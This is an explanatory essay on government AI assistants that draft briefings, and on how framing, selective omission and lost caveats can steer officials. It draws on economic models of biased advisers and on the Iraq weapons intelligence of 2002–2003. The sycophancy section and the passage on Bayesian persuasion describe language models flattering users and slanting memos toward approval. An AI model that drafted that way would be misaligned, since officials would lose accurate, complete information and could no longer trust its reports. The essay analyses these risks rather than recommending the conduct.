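# AI systems that draft briefings for officials and how they could steer decisions

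## How briefings reach officials and where AI now drafts them

A decision memo, which some governments call a submission, is a short document that sets out a question, the evidence on it and the options for the official who must decide. This official, called the principal, may be a president, a minister or the head of an agency. The principal has rarely seen the studies, letters and legal advice behind the memo, though the drafter has, or should have. Until recently the drafter was always a person. Several governments have now given their staff AI assistants that run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to respond to what a user types. Officials use these assistants to summarise sources and to write or rewrite drafts.

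A memo can push its reader toward one choice through its wording, its omissions or the options it lists, even if every sentence is true. Human drafters have always been able to do this. The added effect of using AI depends on which steps of preparing the memo it handles and who still reads the sources afterwards.

### From question to signature

In a hypothetical case, a health department has run free buses to hospitals in twelve districts for six months to reduce missed appointments. The minister's office asks whether to extend the buses to the whole country. This request already narrows the options, because a minister who asks about buses will probably not receive a paper about text-message reminders.

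An official in the policy team gathers the material: the evaluation of the trial, cost estimates, letters from the districts, and a note from the lawyers. Anything the official doesn't find or open is left out, and nobody further up will know it existed. Then the same official, or a colleague, writes the draft, perhaps condensing two hundred pages into two. Drafting cuts more than any later step, and most of the rewording happens here too.

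Finance officials, lawyers and other departments comment next. An objection may get its own paragraph or only half a sentence. A senior official clears the paper, often after reading only the memo, and may soften a phrase or remove an option that looks hopeless. Staff in the minister's private office decide when the memo goes in and whether to put a summary on top. The minister may have a few minutes for it, and may read little beyond the first paragraph and the recommendation before signing.

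An Australian brief shows the later part of this chain. The Department of Finance's *GovAI* (2026) is a four-page paper about the government's own AI service, prepared for a parliamentary hearing. Its last page lists a contact officer and the senior official who cleared the text, along with a line on consultation and the date the brief went to the minister's office. The form has no line for material the drafter set aside or for whether a person or a machine wrote the first version. The department used the consultation line, where a reader might expect the names of those who commented, to say that sentiment toward the service was "strongly positive". A digital-rights group's concerns about ChatGPT in the public service appear only as a headline in a list of press coverage. A hurried reader would take away the praise and miss the concern, even though nothing in this is false.

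Officials can use an AI assistant at nearly every step. The policy official can load the two hundred pages and ask for a summary or the memo itself. A reviewer can run the draft through a checking tool before clearance. The private office can ask for five bullet points to put at the top of the memo. If AI condenses the material at both the first and last steps, the minister reads a summary of a summary that possibly no person has compared with the evaluation.

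### The same facts, written two ways

Suppose that missed appointments fell from 10 per cent to 8 per cent across the twelve districts while the buses ran. In four of the districts they rose. The department studied no comparison districts without buses, so nobody can tell whether the buses caused the fall. A national service would cost £40 million a year. One drafter writes:

> Missed hospital appointments fell by a fifth while the free buses ran. A national service would cost £40 million a year. We ask you to choose between extending the buses nationally and ending them in March.

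Another writes:

> Missed hospital appointments fell from 10 to 8 per cent while the free buses ran, but rose in four of the twelve districts. Without comparison districts, we cannot tell whether the buses caused the fall. A national service would cost £40 million a year. We ask you to choose between extending the buses nationally, running them for another year alongside comparison districts, and ending them in March.

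*Framing* is a choice of wording, order, emphasis or options that changes how a reader judges the same facts. "By a fifth" and "from 10 to 8 per cent" describe the same fall, but the first sounds bigger. The list of options is also framing. In the first memo, a minister who wants to keep the buses has to choose the national scheme.

*Selective omission* means leaving out a fact that would have changed the reader's judgement, while stating only true things. The first drafter did this with the four districts. The definition is limited to facts that would have changed the reader's judgement because every memo leaves out nearly everything its drafter knew, and most of those omissions are harmless. This limit also makes selective omission hard to prove. An accuser has to show what the minister would have thought after reading the missing fact, and ministers don't always give a clear answer about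 that afterwards.

A *caveat* is a statement of doubt, condition or limited evidence attached to a judgement, like the clause about comparison districts. Caveats are easily lost, even when nobody means to mislead, because removing one usually makes a sentence shorter and clearer. An editor who wants a crisper page will be tempted to cut them, and so will an official who asks an AI system for a crisper page.

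A fact-checker who compared each sentence of the first memo with the evaluation would pass all three.

### Redbox and its successors in Britain

The British government built its own drafting assistant. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), named it Redbox after the red despatch boxes that carry ministers' papers. According to the official transparency record, DSIT's *Redbox*, 2,000 civil servants in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and the prime minister's office used it in February 2025, and it processed 7,000 documents that month. They used it to summarise long documents and to write first drafts of reports, letters and memos.

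According to that record, Redbox converted every upload to plain text, and DSIT warned that pictures, headings, tables and footnotes might get lost in the conversion. Authors often put their caveats in footnotes, and the four bad districts would have been in a table. The caveats and the districts could both disappear before the model processed the document, and a summary faithful to the converted text would still omit them.

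DSIT left users to check the answers themselves, with a reminder under each one that language models make mistakes. It said the tool was meant to give access to models, not to evaluate them. Users could rate each answer from one to five stars, and the developers reviewed the ratings every month. These ratings show whether the drafter found an answer helpful, but they are a poor way to find omissions, because an official who asks for a summary to avoid reading the document cannot know what the summary left out.

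By summer 2025 Redbox had over 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. That is about five messages per user, which suggests that officials used it more for occasional help than for drafting whole documents. By October the government was winding it down. The Incubator's project page, *Building better government*, explains that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini had become widely available in government, and puts Redbox's lifetime total at 150,000 chats and 1.3 million messages. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the minister for digital government, Ian Murray, told a parliamentary committee of the closure in a letter. The letter also announced the end of Parlex,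 a tool for searching parliamentary debates that had reached more than 700 users.

Drafting has moved to commercial products. AlgorithmWatch found that the Cabinet Office is replacing Redbox with Gemini, and that the Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise. The move also ended the only public count of users and messages, and nothing equivalent has replaced it.

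The business department had meanwhile developed its own branch of Redbox, which it renamed DBT Assist. Of the British tools, this comes closest to the decision memo. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes a "Submissions Checker" that reviews papers before they go to ministers. One policy adviser said that it challenges the clarity of the argument and the evidence, like "an independent pair of eyes". Officials are responsible for any AI-generated summary they put into a submission, according to the paper, because their name is on it. The paper gives no figures for how often the checker catches a missing fact. A checker that receives only the draft could hardly catch the omission in the bus example, since both memos are clear and neither contradicts itself.

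The formal evaluations have mostly covered uptake and benefits to staff. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports on a three-month trial with 20,000 government employees that collected data on adoption and usage. The business department took part with 1,000 licences. Its own evaluation, introduced in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), covered risks, benefits and which groups of users gained more.

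Staff surveys suggest that AI's role may be smaller than it appears. Bowie (2026) reports in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* that only about 26 per cent of civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week. In a survey of over 2,000 managers by the FDA, a civil service trade union, nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administration such as managing meetings. However, a senior official told Bowie that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones, and no department's figures include this use.

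### The Pentagon and its reports to Congress

The American numbers are far larger and harder to establish. The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, opened its platform GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, claimed that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September another senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform at least once and that about half a million of them used AI nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). A day after Harper's article, Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) also attributed its figure to a top official.

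These figures are inconsistent, since one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged in. Either Mazol's total was out of date or the officials were counting differently. Mazol's figure of half a million is probably the best measure of how far AI has entered daily work. The Department of War reported "tens of millions" of prompts from 1.6 million people in the first six months. Even ninety million prompts would average fewer than sixty per person, so a great many of these users must have tried the platform and gone back to working as before.

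Officials have specifically described using AI to draft reports to Congress. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites government audit data showing that the number of reports Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. These reports serve a similar purpose to decision memos, because legislators who vote on programmes learn about them from the people who run them. Michael described an imaginary employee who loads all the papers into GenAI.mil and is delighted to get in five hours a report that would have taken 200 hours of staff time. His figures are an illustration, not a measurement.

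His colleague Jacob Glassman described an actual case at a conference, reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). A team that had lost staff owed Congress a report, and Glassman told its members to use GenAI.mil and do their best. A week later they told him that it was the best report they had written in five years. He did not name the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with the earlier ones, and the team was judging its own work. Glassman also said that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains.

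The time savings deserve more scrutiny than they have received. Some of the 200 hours in Michael's example would have gone on typing and formatting, which can be cut without harm, but some would have gone on reading, which is how drafters find inconvenient data. An official who signs a report produced in five hours may know less about its subject than the official who signed last year's.

The DoW inspector general has opened a review this year, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, of whether officials have acted on earlier recommendations about policy and procedures. The review does not cover drafting quality. The department also plans to put frontier models, the most capable ones available, on its secret and top secret networks, as Mazol said at the September conference that Harper covered. On those networks, outsiders will have even less chance of comparing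 a draft with its sources.

### New Zealand, Australia and France

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has put the basic version of Copilot on every desktop. *Progress on DPMC's AI Adoption* (Cassidy, 2026), a one-page memo to the prime minister, announces an upcoming pilot of the fuller, licensed version with 20 users and repeats the chief executive's call for "muscular adoption". Cassidy presents AI as a chance to improve decision-making. The department blacked out parts of the memo, and the released text contains no evaluation and does not identify which documents staff draft with Copilot.

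The country's business ministry went further and tested drafts written with Copilot. In *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes*, Templer and Jackson studied the letters that officials write for ministers to send. They found that Copilot was already widely used, but that teams used it in different ways. They tried three ways of prompting it on 30 cases, then had seven people use the best one to answer a simple, a moderate and a difficult letter. Four of them had supporting material such as earlier letters and policy documents. Experts and managers scored each reply out of 30 for quality, relevance, accuracy, tone, agreement with policy, and completeness.

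On simple letters, the people with supporting material averaged 28 points and the others 18. On difficult letters, the averages were 24 and 23. Seven people are too few to settle anything, and one of them has no score for the difficult letter, but the pattern makes sense. Background documents help when they already contain the answer, but a difficult letter needs a new position or careful political judgement. Decision memos mostly resemble the difficult letters. Templer and Jackson also heard that Copilot helped with a sympathetic tone but was weaker at saying "no", which is worrying because a decision memo may need to advise against something.

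Drafting with the tested method was "anecdotally" four to ten times faster. Templer and Jackson therefore recommend that correspondence staff who are not experts produce the draft with Copilot, and that a subject expert check it and sign it off instead of writing it. Some interviewees feared that analysts would lose a way of learning their subject, and were unsure whether officials should tell ministers when Copilot had been used for a letter. The ministry has scheduled tests of a more automated process, which uses a series of AI agents, from November 2026.

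Australia's GovAI is a shared service for the whole federal administration, with training, a catalogue of applications and early tools for procurement rules, grants and redacting documents for release. By early 2026 it had more than 22,000 active users. The Department of Finance planned to trial GovAI Chat, the part of the service that could draft a memo, with up to 5,000 public servants from April 2026 and up to 20,000 from July. The government set aside 166.1 million Australian dollars for GovAI and GovAI Chat, but 137.9 million of it stays in reserve until the department makes a business case that shows value for money. The results the department could cite in February were registrations, site visits, course attendance and favourable comments.

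France tested a similar assistant in 2025 across eight ministries, with up to 10,000 volunteers who used it to draft, summarise and search. OECD's *The Interministerial AI Assistant* (2026), an entry in the organisation's policy database, lists the measures of impact as registrations, active use, numbers of queries and feedback from the ministries. None of these would show whether the summaries left out caveats.

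### Intelligence products

Intelligence agencies have been more open than most departments about using AI to write finished text. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person took part in writing it, and that Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. These assistants would handle basic tasks, and Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts." That distinction is hard to maintain if the basic tasks include sorting and condensing the raw reports, because analysts, like ministers, base their thinking on what reaches them.

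The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, routinely makes such products and labels them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, told a conference that each one carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and that "no human hands" take part in making it, Breaking Defense reported. He wanted the president, the defense secretary and combat commanders to understand the label, according to ExecutiveGov. The label shows readers a product's origin, which ordinary memos seldom do, but doesn't help them see what the product leaves out.

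### What nobody has counted

The public record includes these governments' figures on access, users and messages, and rougher estimates of hours saved. None of these figures shows which memos contained AI text, how much of it survived clearance, or whether a principal decided differently because of it. Outsiders have sought more detail by requesting the prompts. Britain's technology secretary is one of several leaders known to consult chatbots themselves. AlgorithmWatch recounts that the magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven questions the secretary had put to ChatGPT, but that the government rejected later and broader requests as "vexatious". Even with the prompts, an investigator trying to show that a draft tilted a decision would need the sources, the machine's text and the final memo, plus some idea of what the principal would have done with a better draft.

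The American tariffs of April 2025 show how hard it can be to prove that a chatbot influenced a policy. Observers worked backwards from the published rates to a simple formula, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch treats this as a possible case of chatbot influence but calls it "admittedly unprovable". Officials could have arrived at so simple a formula without help. The chatbots had also warned that the method was crude and risky, so if someone in the administration did copy it from one of them, a person left out the warnings.

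## What an official loses by knowing less than the adviser

Economists have worked out how much a better-informed adviser could change a decision, although it is hard to prove that a particular draft changed a particular one. Their models start from *information asymmetry*, meaning that the adviser knows things about the question that the official does not know and cannot easily check. They treat advice as a game between the two, and the result depends on what the adviser can do. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of game, in which the adviser can write anything, can leave out facts but not falsify them, or commits to a reporting rule before seeing the facts. In the basic version of each, the official knows what the adviser wants and allows for it. The losses below therefore assume an alert official, and a trusting one can lose more.

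### When the minister can check nothing

Suppose that the right budget for the hospital buses lies somewhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most that anyone has proposed, and that every value is equally likely. The drafter knows the right figure and the minister doesn't. The minister wants to spend exactly that amount, while the drafter wants to spend 0.1 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one they wanted. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) founded the study of such games, which economists call "cheap talk" because the sender faces no direct penalty for a false message. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025) works through this version of the argument.

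The drafter can't just report the figure. If the minister believed it, a drafter who knew that the right budget was 0.5 would write 0.6. The minister would learn to subtract 0.1, the drafter would then write 0.7, and soon the figures would mean nothing. Vaguer words can still carry some information. Suppose the drafter writes only "low" or "high", and call the border between them *a*. A minister who reads "low" knows that the right budget is between 0 and *a*, and spends the midpoint, *a*/2. A minister who reads "high" spends (1 + *a*)/2. For the words to keep their meaning, a drafter who knows that the right budget is exactly *a* must have no reason to prefer one of them. This drafter wants to spend *a* + 0.1, so that amount has to lie halfway between the two budgets:

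*a* + 0.1 = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2] = (2*a* + 1)/4

This gives *a* = 0.3. "Low" covers everything up to 0.3 and leads to a budget of 0.15, and "high" covers the rest and leads to 0.65. The split is uneven because the drafter always has an incentive to write "high", so the official can believe that word only if it covers such a wide range that it conveys little.

Jiang derives a rule that *n* messages are possible only if 2*n*(*n* − 1) times the bias is less than 1. With a bias of 0.1, two messages meet this condition (0.4) but three do not (1.2). Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two messages fail, and the minister learns nothing useful from the memo.

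With two messages, the minister's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without any advice, so a biased memo is still much better than none. The drafter's bias doesn't raise average spending. The memo says "low" 30 per cent of the time and "high" 70 per cent, which makes the average budget 0.5, the same as with perfect honesty. Both sides lose precision and the drafter gets nothing in return, so the drafter would promise to tell the truth if the minister had a reason to believe the promise.

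The minister would do even better by letting the drafter set the budget. The budget would then always be 0.1 too high, which gives a loss of only 0.01. This result counts against the view that an official should always keep the final say, but it depends on the bias being small and known. The loss formula also leaves out the minister's duty to answer to parliament for the decision.

An adviser can have more room to be honest about a choice between several options than about a single budget. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and wants to sell either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, so the buyer can trust the comparison and buys two-thirds of the time instead of half. Similarly, if a drafter wants more money for health but doesn't mind where it goes, a minister could believe the drafter's advice on whether buses or text-message reminders would do more good.

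This no longer holds if the official is easier to persuade of one option than another. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the decision-maker's view of the projects but ignores what the decision-maker would gain by rejecting them all. If rejection is moderately attractive, the adviser leans toward projects that look better, even when both of them would be better off with another. A drafter might recommend the buses, which a minister can easily picture, because the minister might fund nothing if the briefing recommended the reminders.

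### When the drafter can only leave things out

Much of a memo can be checked with some effort, and a drafter caught in a false statement may be punished. So suppose the drafter never writes anything false but may stay silent. The buses have been evaluated and given a score between 0 (useless) and 1 (excellent), and the drafter wants the minister to think as well of them as possible.

An alert minister learns the score even when a drafter leaves it out. If she assumed that a memo without a score hid an average score of 0.5, every drafter with a better score would report it. Silence would then mean a score below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so drafters with a 0.3 or a 0.4 would report theirs too. The same reasoning repeats until only a drafter with a zero has nothing to gain by reporting it. Milgrom (1981) proved this for a salesman and a buyer in *Good News and Bad News*, where he called the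 buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

The proof works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Ministers usually can't. A memo may omit the breakdown by district because it looked bad, because the evaluators never made one, or because the drafter didn't open the annex. Dye (1985) studied this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, where shareholders don't know whether a company's managers have any news to report.

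Suppose the drafter has a score half the time, and hides it if it is below some cut-off *x*. A silent memo then has two possible explanations. With probability 1/2 the drafter has no score, and the minister's best guess is 0.5. With probability *x*/2 the drafter has a score below *x*, which averages *x*/2. Weighting the two guesses by their probabilities, a minister who reads a silent memo estimates:

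(½ × ½ + *x*/2 × *x*/2) / (½ + *x*/2) = (1 + *x*²) / (2 + 2*x*)

A drafter whose score is exactly *x* should do equally well by reporting or hiding it, so the official's estimate when the briefing gives no score must equal *x*. That gives *x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0, so *x* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The drafter leaves out every score below that.

About 29 per cent of the memos that report no score then hide a bad one, and the rest come from drafters who had none. The minister treats all these memos as if they had scored 0.41. That is a little harsh on drafters who had no score and very generous to one hiding a 0.05, since omission helps a drafter most when the hidden score is lowest.

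The minister can reduce the hiding without reading more if she has better grounds for thinking that the drafter has a score. When the drafter has one 90 per cent of the time instead of half, the same calculation puts the cut-off at 0.24, and at 99 per cent it falls to 0.09. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds a similar effect in a market: the more likely investors are to know whether a firm has received information, the less the firm withholds. This is a good reason to attach a list of the documents the drafter opened.

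AI drafting could make matters worse, because it adds innocent reasons why a briefing might omit information. An official who worked from a Redbox summary might not know about a table that the tool had dropped. The more often this happens, the less a minister can infer from a missing figure, and the safer it becomes to leave one out on purpose.

Short memos create a separate difficulty. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the weakest of these. Suppose a memo on the buses has room for three of the twelve districts. An alert minister will realise that the drafter picked the best three, but only if she knows that there were twelve. Even then, she cannot tell whether the other nine did slightly worse or whether missed appointments rose in some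 of them.

### When the drafter follows a fixed rule

Suppose a minister receives 100 proposals, 30 good and 70 bad. She can't tell them apart, and approves a proposal if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. The drafter wants every proposal approved. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents the same problem with a judge and a prosecutor who wants convictions. The prosecutor decides in advance how to investigate, the judge knows the method, and the law requires the prosecutor to report whatever the investigation finds.

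The drafter's best rule is to write a favourable memo for all 30 good proposals and for 30 of the 70 bad ones, and an unfavourable memo for the other 40. The minister knows the rule, so she works out that 30 of the 60 proposals with favourable memos are good. That just meets her standard, so she approves all 60, including the 30 bad ones. If the drafter praised one more bad proposal, only 30 of the 61 praised proposals would be good, slightly under half, and she would reject everything.

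The official makes 30 mistakes, all by approving bad proposals. With no briefing, she would have rejected all 100 proposals and made 30 mistakes by turning down good ones. Her standard of 50 per cent implies that she minds both kinds of mistake equally, so the memos have not helped her, even though they contained real information, since all 40 unfavourable memos were right. The drafter used all the benefit of that information to get more proposals approved.

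This drafter benefits greatly from being able to commit to a rule. Without that power, if the minister could check nothing, the drafter would praise every proposal, she would ignore the praise, and none would pass. If the drafter could omit facts but not lie, and she knew that it had them, only the 30 good proposals would pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating gets the sender a better result than committing to a freely chosen rule, provided the reader draws the right conclusions from what she reads.

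A stricter minister would do better. If she insisted on a 75 per cent chance that a proposal was good, the drafter could praise only 10 bad proposals alongside the 30 good ones, and her mistakes would fall from 30 to 10. But she would have to keep to that standard, because a drafter who expected her to accept a 60 per cent chance would go on praising too many bad proposals.

Human drafters seldom work by a fixed rule, because they can judge each case and each minister afresh. A language model that a government uses for thousands of memos comes closer to following one, because its developer trained it and the department wrote its standing instructions before any proposals arrived. It may word the same memo differently each time, but Kamenica and Gentzkow's rules also involve chance, since a bad proposal gets a favourable memo three times in seven. Their examples include a school that chooses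 a coarse grading policy and an agency that chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals. If a model tends to drop caveats about missing comparison groups, it will probably do so for buses, schools and prisons alike, whereas an official with the same habit affects only the papers that official drafts.

The comparison fails if the minister doesn't know the rule. The limit of 60 approvals exists only because she understands how little a favourable memo means. If she wrongly believes that only good proposals get one, the drafter can praise all 100 and she will approve them all, making 70 mistakes instead of 30. Ministers may well be closer to this position than to the judge's, because a supplier can update a model, or an official can add instructions, without the minister knowing. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a case in between, in which a central bank's report sometimes follows the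 official rule and sometimes contains whatever the country's leader wants, and the firm that reads it can't tell which.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender picks the rule that wins the most approvals, but a language model may have no such aim. Its slant could be an accident of its training or of a request for a crisper page. It might favour approval on one subject and rejection on another, so the figure of 60 per cent is not a forecast. The harm to the minister still depends on the rule, not the motive behind it. If a model happens to praise 30 of the 70 bad proposals, she makes the same 30 mistakes as she would if the slant were deliberate.

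An AI adviser that follows a fixed rule does have one advantage for the official. Her department can run the same model on old proposals whose results it already knows and count how many of the failed ones get a favourable memo. It can't test a human adviser this way, because a person may remember how the old proposals turned out and will behave differently during a test.

### Setting advisers against each other

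Courts hear both sides in the hope that each will bring out what the other omits. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts examined whether this works when the facts can be verified. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need competing advisers, for much the same reason that Milgrom's sceptical buyer learns everything from one salesman. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition is not generally enough to bring out the facts. In a later paper on competition, Gentzkow and Kamenica restate that it does work if at least one adviser wants the truth known, whatever the truth is.

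In the bus example, a health official would want the minister to know that missed appointments fell overall, and a finance official would want her to know about the four districts where they rose. She learns both facts from them, even if she believes whatever she reads. Two health officials who like the buses would not give her this protection, however carefully they checked each other's work.

Opposed advisers may also search harder. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that it is difficult to motivate one person to look for evidence on both sides if that person's reward depends on the decision. Strong evidence for a scheme and strong evidence against it can cancel out and leave the decision unchanged, so finding the second undoes the reward for finding the first. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes their way, don't have this problem. But each has a reason to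 hide evidence that hurts their own case, and the minister depends on the rival to find it.

More advisers don't always help. Lu (2017) extended the cheap-talk game to several advisers and required the results to hold even if the advisers might make small errors in observing the truth. Then the reader never learns everything, and does best with advisers whose biases are small and opposite. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing a fact is a burden, an extra adviser can leave the reader worse off, because each adviser discloses less when the other discloses more. For example, a busy finance official may not bother to raise the four districts if the health department will probably mention them.

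All of this assumes that the rival has the missing fact, but two drafts from the same language model may both leave it out. Suppose a drafter overlooks the four districts one time in five. Two independent drafters would both overlook them only one time in 25. If both drafts come from the same model and the same flaw causes the error, both will miss the districts one time in five, as often as a single draft would. The rate for real systems is probably somewhere between the two.

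An official can tell one copy of the model to argue for the buses and another to argue against them. The second copy may well include a fact that the first left out as unhelpful, but it can't restore a table that was lost before either copy processed the evaluation. Both memos would then omit the table, and the minister might think she had heard both sides. For an independent view, she needs a rival adviser who works from the original documents, preferably with a different tool or none. Only real trials can settle whether people assigned to play devil's advocate help in practice.

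### Telling the minister what she expects

A drafter with no stake in the policy may still distort a memo to please its reader. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can happen when a supervisor has to judge a worker's performance subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, explains the mechanism using a boss who has a rough estimate of some number and wants a better one. An employee can find one by working hard, and the boss wants to reward that work. But if nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own rough estimate.

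Suppose a drafter's analysis suggests that the buses would prevent 2 per cent of missed appointments, but the minister's speeches suggest she expects 10 per cent. The drafter may decide that 5 per cent is a safer figure to report. The minister then knows less than the drafter about the buses' likely effect. She may also take the report as support for her own view, when the drafter raised the figure to bring it closer to that view.

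Removing the reward would remove the reason both to conform and to work hard. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to avoid incentive pay altogether to keep workers honest, and that the wish to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed "integrity contract" can get both effort and truth from the worker. This removes Prendergast's trade-off in theory, but a civil servant's prospects depend largely on what superiors think of their work, and few superiors could write such a contract.

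Language models can acquire a similar habit, because developers train many of them partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who doesn't know the right answer is in the position of Prendergast's boss, and may give high marks to whatever sounds right. An official who gave a Redbox summary five stars without having read the document was in the same position. The result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to fit answers to what the user seems to want, which researchers have measured in many systems. A flat salary might keep a human drafter honest, but a department that buys a finished model can't undo the rewards used to train it. A human drafter also has to guess what the minister thinks, whereas an official who asks a chatbot to "make the case for extending the buses" has already given it the conclusion.

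## Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2003: caveats lost between the estimate and the briefing

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American and British officials removed caveats from the intelligence in many small steps, and most of them believed its main conclusion. In October 2002 the American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Later inquiries obtained the drafts and interviewed the people who wrote them, so outsiders can trace particular sentences from the first reports to the published versions.

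The main American document was a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative form of written judgement. A senior officer manages the drafting, analysts from each agency argue over the text, and an agency that loses the argument can add a dissent note. Estimates usually take months, but this one took about three weeks, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Senators began asking for it on 9 September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise war. A draft circulated on 23 September, analysts met for one day on the 25th, and the board of agency heads approved the text on 1 October.

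### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA soon concluded that they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In a brief for senior officials on 10 April, it wrote that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", without explaining why. A day later the Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, published a longer analysis that found the tubes only marginally wide enough for centrifuges. In August the department published the dimensions of a rocket that Iraq already made.

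The Robb-Silberman Commission, which President Bush appointed to explain the failure, points out in its *Case Study* (2005) that those dimensions matched the tubes exactly. It found that the Army's rocket specialists had assured the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, although their two main analysts did not know the size of Iraq's rocket. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

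Every agency agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes. The Energy Department thought Iraq was unlikely to do so, since it would have needed at least 10,000 of these inefficient machines to produce enough uranium for one weapon a year. When the CIA told policymakers about the dispute, it added, correctly, that all the agencies agreed the tubes could be used for centrifuges, although the dispute was about what Iraq meant to do with them.

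In the estimate, "most agencies" found that the tubes and some other purchases were "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes. The majority was the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two agencies that mainly collect intercepts and images, so the four agencies that weighed all kinds of evidence were evenly split over the tubes.

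The agencies' agreement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme was also weaker than it looked. Without the tubes, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached this conclusion. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other evidence, which the commission considered flimsy. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the conclusion. The agencies admitted in the estimate that they knew less about the programme than before the 1991 Gulf War, but they put this on page 13, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding it.

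One dissent remained in the short President's Summary, the State Department's view that the evidence showed "at most, a limited" nuclear effort. The president's staff therefore had at least one version that clearly showed the disagreement.

### The drones

Most agencies also judged that Iraq's small drones were "probably" for delivering biological weapons. Iraq had admitted to an earlier plan to use an unmanned fighter jet for this, and analysts assumed the small drones had replaced the jet. The commission found one human source who linked the drones to chemical or biological weapons, while the Senate committee found none in the reports it received. Air Force intelligence, the agency with the most expertise on drones, dissented because it thought such small aircraft were mainly for reconnaissance.

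A more alarming claim was that Iraq might use the drones against the United States. The only evidence of this intention was that an Iraqi buyer abroad had tried to order autopilots along with software that mapped the 50 American states. He later said he had not meant to buy the maps. A CIA analyst first thought he was lying, then found that the supplier's website had offered the software in the way he described.

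Several analysts wanted to soften the statement that the order "strongly" suggested an interest in American targets. Their concerns reached George Tenet, the CIA director, only after the board had met. He kept the word because the agencies had already agreed the text and nobody had confirmed the new information. On 7 October, Bush said in a speech that Iraq was "exploring ways of using these UAVs for missions targeting the United States", although at least one CIA analyst had recommended cutting the reference from a draft. In early March 2003, the CIA told the chairman of the House intelligence committee that the order might have been a mistake, but Congress had authorised the war the previous October.

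### How "we judge" disappeared

Tenet published an unclassified white paper on 4 October 2002, three days after the agencies approved the secret estimate. Work on the paper had begun in May under Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia. He advised the drafter to avoid phrases such as "we believe", because nobody had settled whose name the paper would carry and readers might not know who "we" were. In September his colleagues decided to reuse the estimate's opening summary, called the key judgments, in the paper, and removed the first person from that text too.

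| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
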